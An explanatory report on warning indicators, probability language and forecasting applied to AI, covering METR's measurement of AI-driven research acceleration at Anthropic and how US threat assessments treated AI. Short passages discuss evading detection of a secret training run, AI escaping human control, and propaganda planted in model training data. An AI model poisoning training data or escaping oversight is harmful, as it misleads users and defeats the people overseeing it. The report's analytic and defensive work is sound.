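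A longer list of indicators can produce more false alarms. If an agency watches 20 independent indicators and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm this year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. With 40 indicators, it is about 99%. Leaders who receive false alarms nearly every year will soon stop paying attention to the warnings.

AI companies' revenue shows how an indicator can give a false signal of acceleration. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company's own growth speeds up.

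### What an alarm is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a lab has automated most of its research. They have an indicator that goes off 80% of the time if it has and 10% of the time if it hasn't. In 1,000 such situations, 50 labs would have automated most of their research, and 40 of them would set off the indicator. So would 95 of the other 950 labs.

probability after one alarm = 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

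The alarm raises the probability sixfold but is still more likely to be false than true. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would leave 32 true cases and 9.5 false ones, raising the probability to about 77%.

A second alarm adds almost no evidence if it comes from the same source as the first. When two newspapers quote the same engineer, the second will agree with the first whether or not the engineer is right. Even if the second indicator copies the first 90% of the time and is independent otherwise, its alarm raises the probability only from 30% to 31%. Analysts therefore have to trace each alarm to its origin before counting it.

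Silence is informative as well. If the indicator doesn't sound, the probability falls from 5% to about 1%, provided somebody was really looking.

The threshold determines how often the alarm sounds. A low one catches more real cases and produces more false alarms:

| Threshold | Real cases caught | False-alarm rate | Probability after one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 30% | 14% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 30% |
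| High | 50% | 2% | 57% |

The right threshold depends on what the government will do when the alarm sounds. If this alarm were about fast progress, the low threshold would be enough for the hospital program in the earlier example, which was worth starting above 10%. The emergency plan would require the high threshold, because it needed more than 40%. An agency can use both thresholds and attach a different action to each.

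People can also agree about an alarm but draw different conclusions from it because they started with different probabilities. Someone who started at 20% instead of 5% would reach 67% after one middle-threshold alarm. Analysts should state their starting probability so that readers can see where a disagreement comes from.

### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

The best public measurement of research acceleration comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic. They were there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and drew on about 15 interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of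 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

One indicator was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

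METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but was very uncertain of this estimate. Counting only 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, the same as the AI Futures Project's figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

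Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which are what a government would most want to see. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. An intelligence officer would describe METR as a source with excellent access that depends on Anthropic for further access, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

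Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number. In informal polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Both figures can be roughly right. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' work and experimental computing matter equally, so researchers have to work four times as fast to double the rate of discovery. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates that doubling overall progress takes a 4- to 9-fold speed-up of researchers at first and perhaps 10-fold by now, because easy improvements run out sooner. An agency that took the staff's figure as the pace of AI progress would overstate that pace by a factor of six.

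### When a company sets its own threshold

Anthropic had already written a threshold into its safety policy. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed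 the company's early warning threshold.

The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A better rule would be to act when there is more than, say, a 30% chance that the speed-up exceeds two. Under that rule, a central estimate just below two would have been enough to trigger action in August.

In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra argued that it already had. On November 10, the company amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Counting expectations makes sense because a warning should come before the event, but it also gives the company considerable freedom over when to declare the threshold met.

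METR's estimate and the statement in Anthropic's filing both rest on Anthropic's internal data, so they are not independent warnings. The statement adds a little evidence, since a company preparing to sell shares can face legal penalties for misleading investors. But an analyst who raised a probability from 5% to 30% after the METR report should not raise it to 77% after the filing, which would treat the filing as independent evidence of equal strength.

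Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. If AI can write most of a lab's code while progress stays on trend, the share of code written by AI is a poor indicator of automated research.

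In an interview that The News International reported on November 29, the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. AI may have begun to contribute more after the October figures, or those figures may have measured something narrower. An analyst should ask DeepMind for the index scores since October before choosing an explanation. A finding that DeepMind hasn't accelerated wouldn't rule out acceleration at Anthropic.

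### What an agency could have learned from outside

Without any access, an agency could have learned roughly how fast Anthropic was improving, but not why.

Public test scores would have been the place to start. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when developers started training models to reason. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so its baseline already includes nearly all of that acceleration. Analysts can check for a further change by fitting the scores with a straight line and then with a line that bends, choosing the bent line only if it fits better by enough to justify the extra complexity. Epoch AI has published such tests, which need no secret data.

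Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks an outsider looking only at released models could have argued that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. That argument is hard to defend once unreleased models are included. METR's estimate with the internal models was a speed-up of 1.9, and Anthropic's own public documents were already close to that figure. The document for Opus 5.5 had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, and the one for a Haiku model reported about 1.7. A careful reader could have warned ministers in September that progress had probably sped up by half or more. Many experts had not expected this. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

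Analysts could not determine the cause of the acceleration, because METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI are redacted. They also lacked information on the state of the newest models. Agencies may not spy on an American company to find out, but they can ask, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A modest but useful request would be for a lab to report, for each model, the day most of its staff got access, the model's scores on that day and the computing power used to train it. Analysts could then track progress per unit of compute without learning how the lab achieved it. American agencies may spy on a Chinese lab, but no evaluator like METR works inside one.

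### Using AI to produce warnings

AI could do some of the monitoring. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) found in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint study by SCSP and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises. They mentioned promising cases, including a company's reportedly accurate predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and an American military system, Raven Sentry, that predicted Taliban attacks. They expected AI to be most useful for tracking indicators of conflict across more data than people can read, and for setting out what might happen after a shock, especially in countries that few analysts cover.

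They identified two obstacles. Crises are rare and records of them are incomplete, so a model has little to learn from. Some crises also depend on one person's decision, which may be impulsive.

Rarity also means that most alarms can be false. Suppose a system checks 150 countries every month for a coming coup or invasion, with the same 80% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate as before. If six such events happen in a year, it will catch about five of them and raise about 180 false alarms, so only one alarm in 38 will be real. Analysts would have to check every alarm to find the real ones, so the system is worth having only if each check is quick.

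Models have improved a lot since the April 2025 study, but Balakrishnan and colleagues thought better data would solve more of the problem than better models. They proposed that Britain and the United States first agree on common standards for recording crises, then build a set of specialized models, and only later attempt a full simulation. They wanted analysts to compare the models' outputs as separate pieces of evidence rather than pass them on as finished intelligence. Those outputs may not be independent, however, because three systems built on the same company's model may all make the same mistake. Automated AI research has no past cases from which to draw data. AI can collect and sort signs of it, but people will have to choose the thresholds by reasoning about what must happen first, as Grabo did.

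## Stating how likely and how certain a judgment is

An analyst whose evidence has raised a probability from 5% to 30% still has to express the new probability in words that a minister will understand correctly. American and British agencies now do this with a fixed set of phrases. The idea goes back to a 1951 American estimate whose writers turned out to understand it differently from one another.

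In March 1951, Sherman Kent's Office of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence. Their answers for the chance of an attack ranged from 20% to 80%.

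Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table assigning odds to five phrases, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). They had started with 11 phrases but decided that the evidence could never justify such fine distinctions. They also wanted analysts to keep the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with "serious" or "distinct". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that assigning odds to words gave language a false precision, and he gave up trying to get the table adopted.

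Vague wording continued to cause trouble. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The general responsible for their report meant that the chances were not too good, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

### The American and British scales

Both countries now have official tables much like Kent's. The American one is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The British one, called the probability yardstick, comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the official responsible for analytical standards. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current version, with approximate percentages.

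| American phrase | Range | British phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
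| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales differ most just below 50%. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which sounds much more worrying. The British scale has no phrase for an even chance, and it leaves gaps between its ranges. The American ranges touch, so an analyst can call a 20% chance either "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

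Readers also have to check a document's date and origin, because the same term can stand for different probabilities. *Science advice and the management of risk in government and business* (Omand, 2010) shows a yardstick in which "realistic possibility" meant 25–50%. That range included a 30% chance, which British analysts would now call "unlikely". On NATO's 2016 scale, reproduced in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means anything from 60% to 90%.

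None of these scales works well for very small risks. A British analyst would use the same phrase for a 4% and a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe, though the first is 40 times as large. Analysts should give a number for risks this small.

A former US analyst argues in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that colleagues rarely consult the seven-part scale and would make better use of four broader categories. This change might well get more analysts to use the scale, but broader categories would tell readers less, and most of the current ranges are already 10 to 25 percentage points wide.

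The width of these ranges matters most when one judgment depends on another. Suppose one agency reports that a lab is likely to obtain enough chips for a frontier model, and a second reports that the lab would be likely to succeed in building the model if it had those chips. On the American scale, "likely" means 55% to 80%, so the chance that both happen could be anywhere from 30% (0.55 × 0.55) to 64% (0.80 × 0.80). A reader who sees "likely" twice will probably assume that the combined outcome is also likely. Dhami (2018) warns that such errors can compound as agencies build on each other's reports.

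### How readers interpret the phrases

An official table doesn't help much if readers never look at it. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 members of the public sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. One group saw only the probability phrase, a second could open the official table, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

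When readers saw only the phrase, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. The overlap was 66% when the numbers followed in brackets, while the table and hovering helped much less. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that the scoring penalized precision. Someone who read "likely" as 60–75% scored only 60%, although that range is entirely inside the official one. On a fairer measure, the scores were 51% for the phrase alone, about 60% for the table and for hovering, and 82% for brackets.

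Most participants were Australians with no role in government, and ministers who read intelligence every day may do better. But agencies should still print the range each time, because doing so takes little effort.

### Probability and confidence

An analyst can put the same probability on two events for different reasons. The chance of heads on a fair coin is 50%, and no further study will change it. An analyst might also give a 50% chance that a secretive lab has a better model than its public one, because there is hardly any evidence either way. One good source could move that figure to 10% or 90%.

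Agencies report analytic confidence separately from probability. British analysts rate it as high, moderate or low after considering the quality of the information, how carefully they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers can easily confuse the two in a statement such as "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely".

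American agencies have not always explained what they meant by confidence. The flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, for example, used such language without explanation, according to the National Intelligence University. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring regular checks on whether analysts express uncertainty properly.

Confidence can change what a government should do even when the probability stays the same. Take the earlier example of an emergency plan that wastes $10 billion if AI progress is steady and saves $15 billion if it is fast. Suppose analysts put the chance of fast progress at 45%. Starting now is worth, on average:

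0.45 × 15 − 0.55 × 10 = $1.25 billion

If confidence is high, more research won't move the 45% much, and the government should start. If it is low, three more months of collection might be equally likely to move the estimate to 20% or 70%. The government would then go ahead only in the second case, so waiting is worth:

0.5 × (0.70 × 15 − 0.30 × 10) = $3.75 billion

Waiting is therefore better unless the delay itself costs more than $2.5 billion. With AI research speeding up, it could.

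### Rewriting a vague sentence

An assessment might contain the sentence, "Criminals may well use advanced AI to disrupt hospitals in the near future." "May well" can mean almost any probability, "the near future" gives no date, and "use advanced AI to disrupt hospitals" might include a gang using a chatbot to write one convincing email.

A usable version, with invented figures, would be:

> It is likely (55–75%) that by December 31, 2027, criminals will use an AI agent to carry out most steps in breaking into a British hospital's computer network, forcing the hospital to cancel appointments for at least a day. Confidence in this judgment is low because it relies on tests against undefended practice networks and because hospitals often can't tell which tools an attacker used. The judgment assumes that criminals can still obtain capable open-weight models. The probability would rise if such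 a model regularly beat active defenders in tests, and fall if hospitals began installing urgent fixes within days.

An agency would also have to name who decides whether an AI agent did most of the work. The last two sentences follow from ODNI's rules, which require analysts to state any assumption on which the whole judgment depends, explain what happens if that assumption is wrong, and, where appropriate, list the indicators that would change their minds. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

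### Structured techniques applied to AI

Before analysts settle on a probability, they often use a structured technique, a set procedure meant to expose weak reasoning.

In a key assumptions check, analysts list every assumption behind a judgment and ask what would follow if each were false. For example, analysts who judge that Chinese labs will stay at least six months behind American ones through 2027 are assuming that export controls will keep limiting China's access to chips, that the best Chinese models are not hidden, and that nobody will steal an American lab's weights. The last assumption deserves the most attention because a single theft could close most of the gap at once. In 1949, a similar check might have led the CIA to ask what would happen if Moscow had obtained the American bomb design.

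A red team argues the other side's case or plays its part. AI companies use the same term for people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. An agency that believes it would notice a secret training run could ask a few data-center engineers to plan one. If they find a way to do it with rented chips and small sites, the agency should be less confident that its satellites would detect such a run. The exercise shows that a method exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it.

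Analysts can also use alternative scenarios to test a single judgment. For the Chinese labs, one scenario might begin with a theft, another with a better Chinese chip, and a third with a long American pause in training. Comparing them can reveal indicators that nobody was watching, but a vivid scenario can seem more probable than it is.

The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed to stop analysts from collecting support for the answer they already preferred. Analysts draw a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then mark whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. They discard evidence that fits every explanation equally well. They then favor the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence supporting it.

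ACH has a serious flaw, which is that it gives no guidance on how likely each explanation was to begin with. Suppose a Chinese lab stops releasing models. Analysts think there is a 5% chance that it is hiding a breakthrough and a 95% chance that it has run short of chips. They then learn that it is hiring many engineers, which they would expect 80% of the time after a breakthrough and 40% of the time during a shortage. An analyst using ACH might mark the hiring as evidence against a shortage and conclude that the lab has made a breakthrough. The correct probability of a breakthrough is:

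(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 10%

### Do the techniques work?

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method (ACH) on 50 British analysts. A randomly chosen half first had a half-day of training in it. All 50 then had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 pieces of evidence about the man, such as the languages he spoke. For each piece, they also knew what percentage of each tribe matched it. The most likely tribe had a 46% chance of being his.

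Nine of the 25 analysts using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) chose the correct tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Both groups did only slightly better than random guessing among the four tribes. Three of the ACH group took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 13 of the untrained group. The ACH group was also less consistent, and nine of its members reached conclusions that didn't match their own tables. When the analysts gave a probability for each tribe, their totals averaged 154% without ACH and 177% with it, instead of the required 100%.

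Analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were more likely to consider all the evidence, ask which pieces were most informative, and check whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, and most of the analysts were fairly new to the job. It also gave everyone the four possible answers. In real work, an analyst may fail to think of the right explanation, and ACH might help with that. Dhami and colleagues doubt that ACH would do better on messier real problems, but their experiment couldn't settle the question.

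More generally, the evidence for structured techniques is thin. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that agencies adopted their methods on the word of respected insiders, without systematic tests, and that some of those methods may make analysis worse. Even checking whether a report follows the American standards is difficult. A study described in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* found that single raters were unreliable and that a dependable rating requires at least three.

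Until better evidence arrives, analysts can sensibly use a key assumptions check, which is quick and produces a list of assumptions that readers need anyway. They should use an analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) table to organize evidence, but not to calculate the answer.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

Agencies seldom score their own forecasts. Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat is an exception. From 2005 to 2011, 15 analysts there who covered the Middle East and Africa gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal drafts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 of these forecasts with what happened. In 94% of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50% to an event that occurred or below 50% to one that did not.

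They also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074.

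The forecasts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the forecasts towards the extremes, for example from 75% to 90%, made them fit events much better. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before applying this correction.

These results are impressive but incomplete. About 16% of the original forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could", and about a fifth of the rest were too vague to score cleanly. The forecasts covered a year at most. Some may also have been easy, such as a forecast that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good accuracy and underconfidence, and it found no sign that easy topics were the main explanation.

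IARPA ran a much bigger test from 2011 to 2015, a public tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, written partly by members of one team, lists subjects such as naval clashes in the South China Sea and the gap between Spanish and German borrowing costs. One question, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, was whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before May 10, 2014.

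The winner was the Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers two years of the project, during which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The best forecasters tended to be intelligent, well informed about politics and open-minded, and they stayed accurate over time. Training in probability also helped. People working in teams did about 10% better than those working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*.

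An agency with a spare training day would therefore do better to spend it on probability than on ACH.

### Why this accuracy may not carry over to AI

A good record on six-month political questions is weak evidence that the same analysts can forecast AI. "No change" is often a safe answer over six months in politics but usually a bad one in AI, and some expert forecasters like those in the tournament have badly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks.

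Analysts may also have few past cases from which to estimate a base rate. If they find 200 comparable political crises, 20 of which ended in a coup, they can put the underlying rate at roughly 6–15%. With two coups in 20 crises, the range is about 1–32%. With no past cases, as for automated AI research, the range is 0–100%, so any narrower estimate has to come from argument.

Outcomes are also harder to define for AI. Two experts with the same data may disagree about whether AI has automated research, whereas everyone can agree on whether North Korea launched a missile. The Canadian secretariat's 2023 warning of unexpected leaps in AI capability had the same problem, so nobody could give it a Brier score.

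Forecasters also learn more slowly when the answers take years to arrive. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked as breakthroughs and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales 10 to 15 years later. That is a harsh test, since a technology can matter without selling that much, and the magazine gave no probabilities. But the magazine erred mostly by being too optimistic, while AI forecasters have often been too cautious, so agencies can't fix technology forecasts by shifting them all in one direction.

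Agencies can still build a track record on AI by breaking long-range questions into short-range ones. An analyst who has to judge whether AI will automate research by 2029 could also forecast, every three months, how far models will get on a fixed set of research tasks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already uses the probability yardstick in its public forecasts about AI and hacking, so outsiders can score them. The long-range judgment should carry low confidence until the short-range forecasts have proved reliable. Even then, those forecasts would show only that the analysts can follow a trend, which may break before 2029.

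## What published threat assessments have said about AI

The Annual Threat Assessment is the best public record of how American agencies' view of AI has changed, because the agencies write it every year for the same readers in Congress. The 2023 assessment covered AI in a short passage on new technologies. The 2026 assessment gave AI its own section, but its judgments were no easier to check.

### Four editions side by side

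The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2023 Annual Threat Assessment is dated February 6, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It grouped AI with biotechnology as fields that were moving faster than governments could set rules for them. The trade newsletter WTTL highlighted the assessment's main judgment on technology, that China would remain the top threat to American competitiveness and was targeting companies' commercial and military secrets.

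| Edition | Where AI appears | Dangers linked to AI | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | A short passage, with biotechnology | Technology outrunning the rules | Top threat to US technological competitiveness |
| February 2024 | "Disruptive Technology", and under China and Russia | Deepfakes, computer viruses, new chemical weapons, repression of dissidents abroad | Pursuing AI for surveillance, medicine and weapons; no target date |
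| March 2025 | Under individual countries, with no section of its own | Influence operations, deception in war, Russian battlefield use | "Almost certainly" has a strategy to overtake the US by 2030 |
| March 2026 | Its own section, beside quantum computing | Targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, autonomy | Most capable competitor; aims to lead by 2030 |

The 2024 edition of the U.S. Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment, which used information available up to January 22, 2024, covered the widest range of dangers. Analysts listed AI-generated viruses and new chemical weapons among the possible unintended consequences of AI. They expected governments to use generative AI against critics living abroad. They also wrote that Russia was learning to make deepfakes good enough to fool experts, and that people in war zones might be especially valuable targets for these deepfakes.

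The U.S. Intelligence Community organized its 2025 Annual Threat Assessment by actor, starting with drug traffickers and terrorists, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI no longer had its own section, and the report instead covered it under whichever country was using it. This structure works well for missiles, which always belong to an actor, but it leaves no obvious place for an AI accident or for an American company's model that no foreign power controls.

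The agencies' strongest probability phrase about AI also dates from 2025, when they judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. On the American scale, that means a 95–99% chance that the strategy exists, but China's State Council had already published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 back in 2017. The judgment that the Chinese military "probably" planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and deceive an enemy was more informative, because Beijing had not announced that. None of the editions from 2024 to 2026 gives the probability that China will succeed in taking the lead.

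The 2025 edition also repeats, word for word, the 2024 edition's sentence calling Chinese firms world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. Repeating it is reasonable if nothing had changed, but readers can't tell whether anyone checked. The information cut-offs were 14 months apart, and DeepSeek released R1 in between. The 2025 section on Chinese technology mentions a boom in Chinese generative models without naming DeepSeek or describing how good the models were.

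### The March 2026 text

The 2026 edition came out on March 18 and covers information available through March 14. It has less than two pages on AI, which the U.S. Intelligence Community calls a "defining technology for the 21st century." The Intelligence Community argues that staying in the lead gives the United States a first-mover advantage.

The most concrete statement is that armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, which the agencies consider a significant shift in modern warfare. The agencies later add that AI, combined with drones and commercial satellite images, will make real-time surveillance and targeting available to many armed forces. They are more tentative about weapons design, cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles, where they mention only AI's "potential".

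The agencies advise that it is essential for humans to keep control of the machines and of how AI is used, but they don't estimate which systems might escape control, how likely that is, or what the first sign would be. After listing military and intelligence uses, they add only that careful engineering is needed to reduce the risks of autonomy before anyone deploys these applications widely. They seem to have had in mind mainly a government's own weapons and software, not a commercial model acting by itself on the internet.

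The agencies explain how China is spreading AI at home and abroad, using a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships. But they don't estimate the size of the American lead.

The AI section contains none of the official probability phrases. Elsewhere in the report, analysts write that Beijing "probably" will keep seeking unification with Taiwan short of conflict this year, and that hackers "almost certainly" will continue their attacks. They write that AI's impact will grow "during the coming years", which would be true in almost any future. The section also doesn't mention AGI.

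The report focuses mainly on the next year, which explains some of the vagueness, but the agencies look much further ahead on some subjects. They project that the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Right after the AI section, they define a future quantum computer by its ability to break today's encryption and state that no country has built one. They could have defined a similar threshold for AI, such as a system that can do most AI research without people, and stated whether one existed. That wouldn't have required them to predict when one would be built.

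Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, went further than the written report in her opening statement to the Senate that day (ODNI, 2026). She said AI "will likely accelerate" threats in cyberspace and gave the example of hackers who had used an AI tool in August 2025 to steal data and extort governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. The report's cyber section doesn't mention AI, even where it describes ransomware gangs moving to faster, high-volume attacks. She also warned of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", which is broader than anything in the report's AI section. Her testimony was the agencies' clearest public statement on both subjects.

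### Military use

Governments broadly agree that AI is changing war but disagree about who is making it more dangerous. American analysts wrote in the 2024 edition that the Chinese military was researching AI for missile guidance, target detection and autonomous systems. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China's foreign ministry urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through it and to keep weapons under human control. As a diplomatic document, the paper is poor evidence of what the Chinese military is doing, but it shows which accusations Beijing expects to have to answer.

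The American agencies have been more specific about Russia. In 2025 they reported that Russia had used AI-enabled equipment to counter drones in Ukraine, and judged that its experience with AI there would probably improve its tactics in any later war with NATO. They also expected Russia to work more closely with China on AI. In their 2026 assessment, they cautioned that talk of "adversary alignment" exaggerates how deeply Russia, China, Iran and North Korea cooperate.

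AI may be an exception to that caution. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) recounts a joint investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde that described a proposed exchange of Russian combat data for Chinese AI capacity. According to Ukrainian intelligence, a Russian drone now in use has already benefited from the exchange. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such a deal, so the claim needs confirmation, but it is specific enough for an agency to test by examining captured drones.

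### Biological and chemical weapons

In 2023, according to WTTL, American intelligence agencies named four technologies that could lead to new biological weapons: bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing. They named the same four in 2024 and 2026, without adding AI. Their 2024 report did connect AI with new chemical weapons, but in a different chapter, and the 2026 chapter on weapons of mass destruction does not make that connection.

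The British government's 2023 paper *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* warned that violent groups could use generative AI to assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security reported to the president that AI could change how accessible such attacks are and how likely they are to succeed. In 2025 a Chinese standards committee listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk in its AI safety framework.

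The evidence also grew stronger over this period, notably from the UK AI Security Institute's biology tests. The American agencies may have good reasons to think those results matter little in practice. If so, a sentence explaining why would have been more useful than the old list.

### Influence operations

In 2024 American intelligence agencies thought Russia might use generative AI to reach Western audiences, and observed China experimenting with it. In 2025 they reported that pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures the year before to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion. They expected China to use such methods more often as AI made them more effective and harder to detect.

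The AI section of the 2026 US threat assessment doesn't mention disinformation. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reported that the assessment skipped disinformation, although the agencies still list it among Russia's tools without connecting it to AI. The public text doesn't show whether the agencies think the danger has shrunk. Politics may have played a part, since Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard had announced in August 2025 that she was eliminating her office's center on foreign influence operations as redundant.

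Before Canada's 2025 election, the country's cyber agency assessed that China, Russia and Iran would very likely use AI tools to try to interfere, but that AI-enabled activity was very unlikely to fundamentally undermine the election's integrity. Giving separate probabilities for the attempt and the damage makes the judgment more useful, because readers who saw only the first would worry too much. The election also set a date by which people could start checking both predictions.

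The American reports don't cover newer methods, such as getting propaganda into the data used to train models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarize findings by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which examined a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. English-language items in the archive from a pro-Kremlin network rose from 37 to roughly 40,000 in the year to November 2025. Once a model has learned from such material, blocking the website no longer helps, and the developer may have to retrain the model. The count shows that models could be exposed to the material but doesn't show how much it affects them, since 40,000 pages are a tiny part of the archive and developers filter what they use.

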